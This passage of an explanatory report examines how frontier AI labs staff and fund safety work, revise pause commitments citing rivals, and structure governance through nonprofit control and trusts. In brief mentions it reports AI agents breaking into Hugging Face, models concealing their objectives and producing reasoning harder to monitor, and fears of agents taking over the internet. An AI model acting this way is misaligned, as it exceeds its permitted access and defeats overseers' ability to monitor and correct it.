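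Altman's opinion of the research may also have contributed. Tech Brew quotes him saying that his "vibes don't match" much of the traditional work on AI safety. An executive who doubts the value of some research might cut it even without competition. After the closure, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI may therefore have cut long-term research while spending more on product safety.

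### Later departures and reorganisations

By August 2024 at least eight more researchers had left, including another cofounder, John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

The public record of such reasons is incomplete, particularly before mid-2024. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested shares from people who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it. Until then, departing employees with complaints had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

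OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests a year earlier, was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes this as the second merger of safety and research in under two years. A merger can help safety researchers influence a model while it is still in training, but it can also put them under a manager who is responsible for producing the next model.

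The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's denial. Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says the team still exists and that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The evidence shows a change in who is responsible for the risks as a whole, but not a cut in staff, since nobody appears to have lost a job. The change came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

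Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), the researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's rules at the time.

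Korbak had been studying why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies not to build models that nobody can monitor. In neither account of the firings was a launch or a foreign rival the cause. But the researchers warned that colleagues would now be afraid to work with outsiders. That fear would reduce what the remaining staff can do, even with the same headcount.

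David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. He blamed the pace of releases most directly, writing in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also wrote that the company's method of releasing products, finding problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

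Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September, the best-known resignation of the autumn, should not be counted as a loss of safety staff, because he worked on building models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he left with a warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI.

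### What the labs disclose now

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff they had on each safety team. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in its Safety Center. All of them work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including Preparedness, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and work against scheming. Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-team and safeguards groups. Meta named one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't answer the survey. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

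Anthropic has since announced two transfers of staff to safety and security. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. It began moving 150 product engineers to security in April, so the two transfers total more than 250 people if nobody is counted twice. Neither announcement included the number of people already working on safety.

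Money is even harder to trace. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describe a duty to develop AI responsibly but give no figures for safety staff or spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the prospectus, which include $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in computing commitments but no safety budget. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company to investors.

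American accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending but have no category for safety, so the omission of a safety figure is not suspicious in itself.

The largest sum on record is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, rather than the lab, has initially committed to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. It has not committed a fixed share to resilience, which includes outside testing, industry standards and basic safety research. Some of the money may therefore pay for work that no AI lab does.

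### Why the figures are hard to compare

The survey asked companies to separate product safety from long-term research. The distinction matters because profit pressure can affect the two in opposite ways. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, but not when a lab researches how to control systems that don't exist yet. A lab that moved 20 people from long-term research to jailbreak prevention would report the same number of safety staff, even though it had given up work its customers would never pay for. OpenAI's count of safety staff might have barely changed when it closed its Superalignment team and gave the members other jobs.

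Some safety work also benefits the business. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers reduces harmful replies and makes the model more helpful. Protecting a model's weights from theft also protects a valuable trade secret. A lab could reasonably count all of this work as safety spending or none of it, and the choice could change the size of its reported safety budget several times over.

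Adding up team sizes can easily count some people twice when teams overlap. OpenAI's survey answer lists Preparedness and "dangerous capability evaluations" separately, although testing for dangerous capabilities was a large part of what Preparedness did. The survey asked companies to count each person only once, which would avoid this error.

Growth is a problem even when the numbers are accurate. The table shows an invented lab that triples in size.

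| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 500 | 1,500 |
| Safety staff | 50 | 90 |
| Safety share of staff | 10% | 6% |
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Chips for safety | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Safety share of chips | 5% | 3% |
| Major releases | 2 | 6 |
| Safety staff per release | 25 | 15 |

The lab could truthfully announce that it had increased its safety staff and safety computing power by 80 percent, even though safety's share of both total staff and total computing power had fallen by 40 percent.

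The better measure depends on the work. Researchers only have to discover a new way of detecting deception once, so the total matters most for that research. Monitoring has to grow with the activity it covers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. At that ratio, a lab with three times as many agents needs three times as much monitoring. For checks before a launch, staff per release is more useful than the total or the share.

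Large absolute numbers can also mislead. A company running a million chips at once would complete OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of jailbreak searches in 42 minutes.

### Did the changes follow launches, money or governments?

The table compares the main changes with other events at the time. It includes Anthropic's transfers because, if a pressure leads to cuts, it should also ease before increases.

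| Date | Change | Lab's nearest flagship launch | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment | GPT-4o, 4 days before | Sutskever leaves that week |
| April 2026 | Anthropic starts moving 150 engineers to security | Mythos Preview, same month | Dispute with the Defense Department earlier in the year |
| July 10, 2026 | Press reports that OpenAI is merging safety with research | GPT-5.6, 1 day before | US suspension of Fable 5 ended 10 days before |
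| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides up Preparedness work | GPT-5.6, about 3 weeks before | Share sale in preparation; Hugging Face break-in |
| Around October 1, 2026 | OpenAI fires three researchers | GPT-6.1, September 29 | US–China dialogue agreed in September |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announces over 100 more transfers to safety | Fable 5.2, 21 days before | Share sale that month |

OpenAI's changes to its safety teams came close to its launches, but this is weak evidence that the launches caused them. About a quarter of all days in 2026 fell within two weeks after an OpenAI flagship release, so a change could easily fall in that period by chance. Managers may also wait until a launch is over before they reorganise, to avoid disrupting it. And closing a team after a launch can't free any chips for that launch. The refusals of Superalignment's requests for computing power in the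 months before GPT-4o would be better evidence, but their dates are not public.

The Preparedness change has the clearest link to money. According to Constantin's account of the Financial Times report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share sale, although it disputes that it disbanded the team. Anthropic did the opposite, and was already a $1 trillion public company when it announced the new transfers, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). That fits the prediction that a lab becomes more careful once its money is secure. However, Anthropic had plenty of cash before the sale, and public alarm about the summer's break-ins could also explain the transfers.

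There is less evidence for state competition as a cause. Leike and Robinson both blamed products or launches, and none of the reported reasons for OpenAI's changes involves China or a government request. In his September essay, Amodei also says that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, although he gives the danger of leaving AI to "authoritarian powers" as a reason to build it at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, describes commercial competition as a source of progress and discusses national interests separately, but blames neither for weak safety.

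Amodei's November announcement allows a rough comparison of profit pressure and state competition. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. A delay of this length therefore threatens a lab's commercial position more than its country's lead.

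Dated records of computing requests would do most to show why labs deny chips to their safety staff. Suppose a lab refused 40 safety requests in a year, 30 of them in the six weeks before a launch, although such periods made up only a third of the year. That would be good evidence that the lab was diverting chips from safety work to launches. If the chips went to a government contract instead, state competition would be the better explanation. Refusals spread evenly over the year would suggest that executives simply gave safety work a low priority.

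Safety headcounts would help if labs published them on the same date every year, counted each person once and separated product safety from long-term research. Internal memos about each reorganisation could show whether managers planned it before a launch or a share sale.

Outsiders could check all of this without the lab having to publish it. Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI, and Amodei wants the law to require something similar at every lab. Evaluators with that access could compare the chips a safety team asked for with the chips it got. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their firing as a reason to give outside evaluators less access or end its work with METR.

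## Safety commitments and the reasons labs give for changing them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their safety frameworks. The table compares what each company promised about stopping with when rivals' actions allow it to loosen that promise.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Condition involving rivals | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: stop scaling up if its models outgrow its safeguards | February 2026: delay a potentially catastrophic model, with an exception | Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" | None |
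| OpenAI | December 2023: no release if the risk left after safeguards is above "medium", no further development if it is above "high" | April 2025: release highly capable models with sufficient safeguards; halt at "Critical" until it has defined adequate ones | Another lab develops or releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Any frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if a model reaches a warning threshold before its safeguards are ready, put it on hold or add further checks | February 2025: some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules | Any relevant organisation |
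| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model whose "critical" risk it can't reduce | 2026: more detail on threats, including loss of control | In the 2025 version, a threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | None; similar help from any source counts |

Anthropic's exceptions have a longer history than the table shows. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy, points out that the original pause was "implicit" in the system's logic, and that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The 2023 policy also had an emergency exception for a reckless bad actor "such as a rogue state", the only mention of a state in any of these clauses. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and within a week SaferAI, which grades labs' risk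 management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The October version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

The 2026 exception is much broader. In 2024, Anthropic could relax its rules only if a rival was doing something dangerous. Under the sentence Axios quotes from the revised policy, Anthropic doesn't have to delay if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. If three labs within a few months of each other all adopted that sentence, none would have to delay, however dangerous their models were, because none would have a significant lead.

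OpenAI's clause is narrower. To use it, the company must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A lab that reaches a new capability first can't use the clause, because no rival has a comparable system yet. The clause therefore can't explain why a leading lab hurries, though it can explain why a lab that is behind relaxes its safeguards.

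The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one careless lab's model, a second model adds little to the danger. But if each of five labs has an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent, so each lab's contribution to the risk still matters even when the others are careless.

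Google's condition is vaguer because it sets no threshold for how many organisations have to adopt similar rules. Meta's condition doesn't mention competitors but still depends on what they release, because a model can't "uniquely enable" an attack that another lab's model already makes possible.

Under the rulebook test, these clauses suggest competition between developers, or a lab's belief that it ought to lead, more than rivalry between states. But Chinese labs are developers too, so an open-weight release from China could trigger OpenAI's exception as easily as a launch by xAI.

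### The index's finding and the companies' defence

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Their views matter less for this finding than for the index's letter grades, because anyone can check the finding by comparing two versions of a pledge.

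The finding is strongest for Anthropic, which made an existing promise depend on its lead, and weaker for OpenAI, whose 2025 framework still required a halt at "Critical". Early evidence that Astra might reach that level was one reason OpenAI gave for pausing part of its training in August 2026.

Some parts of the frameworks improved while the pause pledges got weaker. The institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and Google with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. But it says it is still unclear who at Google can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Even a firm promise to stop does little if the people who want to launch can decide that the condition for stopping has not been met.

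California law may also have encouraged softer wording. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine large developers that break their own published frameworks, so a vague commitment carries less legal risk than a firm one. This could have influenced Anthropic's revision in February 2026, but not the changes OpenAI and Google made in 2025.

Money is harder to connect to the changes. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic weakened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, but the company's valuation rose so steadily that almost any series of changes would fit this pattern. Anthropic had also announced $30 billion of new funding less than two weeks before the February revision, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain that revision, though pressure to justify the price investors had just paid might.

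The companies' main defence is that a careful lab that stops alone only hands the lead to a careless one. Memorandum, a newsletter, summarises Anthropic's view this way: safety commitments are hard to sustain when competitors aren't bound by the same constraints. Anthropic added in its revised policy that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Memorandum calls the logic coherent but says that every participant in every arms race has used it.

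Most of the competitors had made the same promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, seven of the nine companies in the index, including xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. But nobody could enforce the pledge or check whether the signatories were keeping it.

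### Would stopping alone hand the lead to a careless lab?

Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful system. The careful lab's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless lab's a 30 percent chance. If both continue, the overall risk is 20 percent. If the careful lab stops, the risk rises to 30 percent, so the defence for continuing is correct on these numbers.

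But this reasoning assumes that the careless lab would be just as careless without a competitor. Some of that 30 percent risk may come from the race itself. If the careless lab slowed down once it was alone, and its risk fell below 20 percent, the careful lab would make the world safer by stopping.

The models of commercial racing differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, the others also slow down somewhat, while in Polborn's, one lab's restraint achieves nothing. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, so his result doesn't address the claim that a less careful lab would take over.

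The defence can also justify taking more risk. Suppose the careful lab could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent by cutting its testing, which would double its risk to 20 percent. If the rival's risk is 30 percent, this would be a mistake, because it would raise the overall risk from 20 to 22 percent. But if the lab believes the rival's risk is 60 percent, cutting its testing appears to lower the overall risk from 35 to 28 percent.

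Suppose both labs reason this way, each sincerely believing that it is protecting the world from the other. Each has a true risk of 10 percent and believes the other's is 60 percent. Both cut their testing, neither gains an advantage, and the real risk rises from 10 to 20 percent.

In the extreme case, a lab is certain it will lose if it is careful and win if it rushes. It should then accept any risk lower than its rival's. If it estimates the rival's risk at 60 percent, it can justify 59 percent for itself. The argument has no other limit, so a lab that relies on it should say how dangerous it thinks its rivals are, and on what evidence. None of the four companies' competitor clauses requires such an estimate.

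The defence is also a much stronger argument against a permanent stop than against a short delay. A lab three months ahead of its rivals can test for another six weeks and still be ahead. A lab level with its rivals would fall six weeks behind, but labs have repeatedly overtaken one another since 2023, which suggests that it could usually catch up.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that labs must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He had become convinced of this because AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

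He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Current models can, so researchers could now use an extra year or two productively.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
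3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments, and he notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

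The second essay, from the end of November, proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that Anthropic can counteract it with a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

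He admits that although a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects the idea that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading.

That footnote weakens the case that a safe lab has to lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this objection and adds that Anthropic's example encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so in his view this is a poor trade. Someone who thinks good practices can make the risk very small, as Amodei does, will judge it more favourably.

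Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to Mowshowitz, he also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On this account, rivalry with China is a reason to keep building AI, but commercial competition explains more of the current haste.

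Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but doubts that Amodei should manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when the first essay appeared. A common speed limit would help preserve Anthropic's position, so the company's support for one is weak evidence that it would sacrifice anything.

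### What Anthropic tells investors

Investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in its prospectus, so Anthropic had to be more careful there than in an essay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. The company also warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

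Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned behavior in internal use could undermine that work. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

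Yet the company plans to rely on them more. In his reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would accept a limit on everyone but intends to keep going without one. A lab might behave this way because it is in a commercial race or because it believes that slowing down alone is useless.

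Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. Yet in November Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, so it may not have had the "significant lead" that its policy requires for a delay. The company therefore acted somewhat more cautiously than it had committed to.

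Most of the individual warnings deserve little weight, because companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, and almost every technology company warns that it could fall behind competitors. Mills reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's. The warning about dependence on recursive self-improvement is more informative because it is specific to Anthropic's plans.

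Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions move faster, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company thinks its caution could hurt its relations with the government as well as its sales.

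### OpenAI's position and the conditional offers to pause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The 2025 framework, by contrast, allows safety requirements to be relaxed in response to a careless rival's conduct. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the charter's condition.

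OpenAI's current position on coordination is close to Anthropic's. Karpf reports that Altman responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, as did Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company. OpenAI has also called for global institutions that could slow development when necessary. But the Future of Life Institute says the reassuring public messages from OpenAI's leaders do not match the company's commercial conduct or its stance on legislation.

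The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would also support a pause. All three offers depend on a joint, verifiable stop that includes Chinese labs. None of the companies offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

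A lab's offer to pause if its rivals do can be sincere and still never take effect. If six labs each had an 80 percent chance of accepting the same terms and decided independently, all six would accept only about 26 percent of the time. A company can therefore support a pause in public while giving up almost nothing. These offers would be more informative if they included a draft of acceptable terms, or a smaller step that the company would take if only its American rivals joined.

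Anthropic's competitor clause and its support for a joint pause are closely connected, as their timing shows. About three months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, its cofounder Jack Clark argued that the whole industry should consider a slowdown, according to Memorandum. A company would make both choices if it believed that only collective restraint works, or if it wanted to stay free to compete while appearing responsible.

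### What a stated reason can prove

A lab benefits from citing either commercial or state competition. If it blames commercial rivals, it can present the problem as the industry's rather than its own and call for a rule that also binds its competitors. If it blames China, it can ask for export controls, government support or lighter regulation. Such lobbying has a long history. A lab can also benefit from refusing to compromise: Axios reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon.

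A lab's stated reason for revising its safety framework should change an outsider's opinion only a little. Suppose commercial rivalry is the main cause of half of all revisions, and labs cite competitors in 90 percent of those cases but also in 60 percent of the others, because competition is a convenient excuse. When a lab cites competitors, the probability that rivalry was the main cause rises only from 50 to 60 percent.

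A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic gains little from telling investors that its safety research may not keep up with its models, and OpenAI gained little from admitting that security work had delayed its research. When a lab weakens a rule and blames its rivals, its statement is weaker evidence because it gives the lab an excuse whether or not rivals were the reason.

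Anthropic also describes its rivals differently depending on the subject. Its policy refers only to a "lead", its prospectus mentions less regulated regions when discussing Western rules, and Amodei cites authoritarian states when explaining why Anthropic won't stop. Minutes of the meetings where executives approved the February 2026 revision could show which rivals they had in mind. Without them, the best check is whether Anthropic delays its models when an American competitor has a setback, or only when Chinese labs fall further behind.

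## Nonprofit control, capped profits and public benefit corporations

The executives who write a company's safety framework can also change it, but the company's legal structure is harder to change. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal structures so that ordinary investors would not make the final decision when profit and safety conflict.

### How each structure limits profit pressure

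Shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argues that these rights push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Each of the structures below reduces investors' usual power or their possible gains.

| Structure | Where | Power it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | OpenAI, since 2019 | Appoints the company's directors; since 2025 a committee can also stop a release | Staff and partners can leave |
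| Profit cap | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Limits what investors can earn | No effect until returns are very large |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic; OpenAI since 2025; xAI until 2024 | Changes what directors must weigh | Only shareholders can sue to enforce it |
| Trust with a special share | Anthropic, since 2023 | Appoints a majority of directors | Others can change the trust |
| Founders' special share | Anthropic, since November 2026 | Outvotes public shareholders | Depends on the founders' own judgment |

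Public benefit status on its own is the weakest of these constraints. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't fix how much weight directors must give to the company's public purpose, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit. Directors who delay a dangerous model therefore have a defence against investors who object, but the public can't force them to delay one. Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for adding the trust.

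### What a 100-fold profit cap does

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In March 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment. The cap was 100 times for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the nonprofit would receive any profit above the caps.

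Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1 percent of a company's future payouts. A 100-fold cap limits that investor to $1 billion.

| Total the company pays out | Investor's return without a cap | Investor's return with the cap | Extra for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
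| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap makes no difference until the company has paid out $100 billion. If later share sales dilute the investor's stake to half a percent, the threshold rises to $200 billion. To reach the cap within ten years, the investment would have to grow by 58 percent a year.

How much the cap reduces the incentive to rush depends on the size of the payout. Suppose rushing a launch would raise the company's chance of success by two percentage points. If a successful company would pay out $50 billion, rushing is worth $10 million to this investor, with or without the cap. If it would pay out $1 trillion, rushing is worth $200 million without the cap and only $20 million with it. A cap could therefore weaken a race for an enormous prize, such as the first superintelligence, without affecting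 ordinary competition for customers.

The cap might eventually make investors cautious, because an investor close to it has little to gain from another gamble and still has a lot to lose. But this would happen only after the company had become extremely profitable, and investors would still want their money sooner.

OpenAI also loosened its profit cap before abolishing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would grow to 619-fold after ten years.

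### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. Five days later OpenAI announced an agreement for his return, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

The staff had the most immediate leverage. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power, held a licence to its technology and offered jobs to everyone who left. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft, an ordinary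 profit-seeking corporation, would have had the people, the chips and much of the technology. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to take Altman back.

The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. But many were also loyal to him, and the board had given them almost no explanation. Their threat doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

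Accounts differ on how far safety concerns motivated Altman's dismissal, so it was not a clear contest between safety and profit. Gioino says the directors reportedly acted in part over safety concerns, but Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have used their legal powers to prevent the launch.

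In a paper that Gioino describes, Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission can end up damaging it. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. The deal gave independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 they decided not to renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits against Unilever followed, and its market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and granted the Israeli licensee permanent rights.

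Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed, the safety-minded directors left and prominent safety researchers later followed. But OpenAI's directors acted without preparing the staff or explaining themselves, so their failure may reflect poor execution as much as a bad structure. The comparison also doesn't show whether OpenAI would have been safer if its directors had lacked the power to dismiss the chief executive.

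### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the company. Investors wanted a more conventional arrangement, and SoftBank, which planned to invest up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. But charity law gives state attorneys general the power to protect a nonprofit's assets and purpose. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

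The final deal, in October 2025, turned the company into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint every director.

The attorneys general also secured conditions on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors trade one against the other. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

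Fried doubts that these conditions will hold in a conflict. He says that Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly supervise themselves. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if the structure threatened the price of a share sale. He is less concerned that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the safety veto remains. A veto that delayed a valuable product would be good evidence that the committee has real power, but OpenAI has not announced one.

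Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its move away from its charitable origins. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, but the case revealed much about how the company had worked. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after Altman's dismissal. Trust in Altman was therefore a central issue, and some directors were willing to give up OpenAI's independence.

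Emails that emerged from the dispute help explain why OpenAI gave up its original form. In 2017 its founders worried that DeepMind's leader might gain control over a system as capable as humans. In December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year to matter alongside Google and DeepMind. OpenAI had no significant product revenue to protect then. Its leaders sought capital largely to beat a rival, and partly because they thought the rival's victory would be dangerous. Their belief that the world would be safer with OpenAI ahead thus helped bring in the investors who later pressed it to make a profit.

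### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

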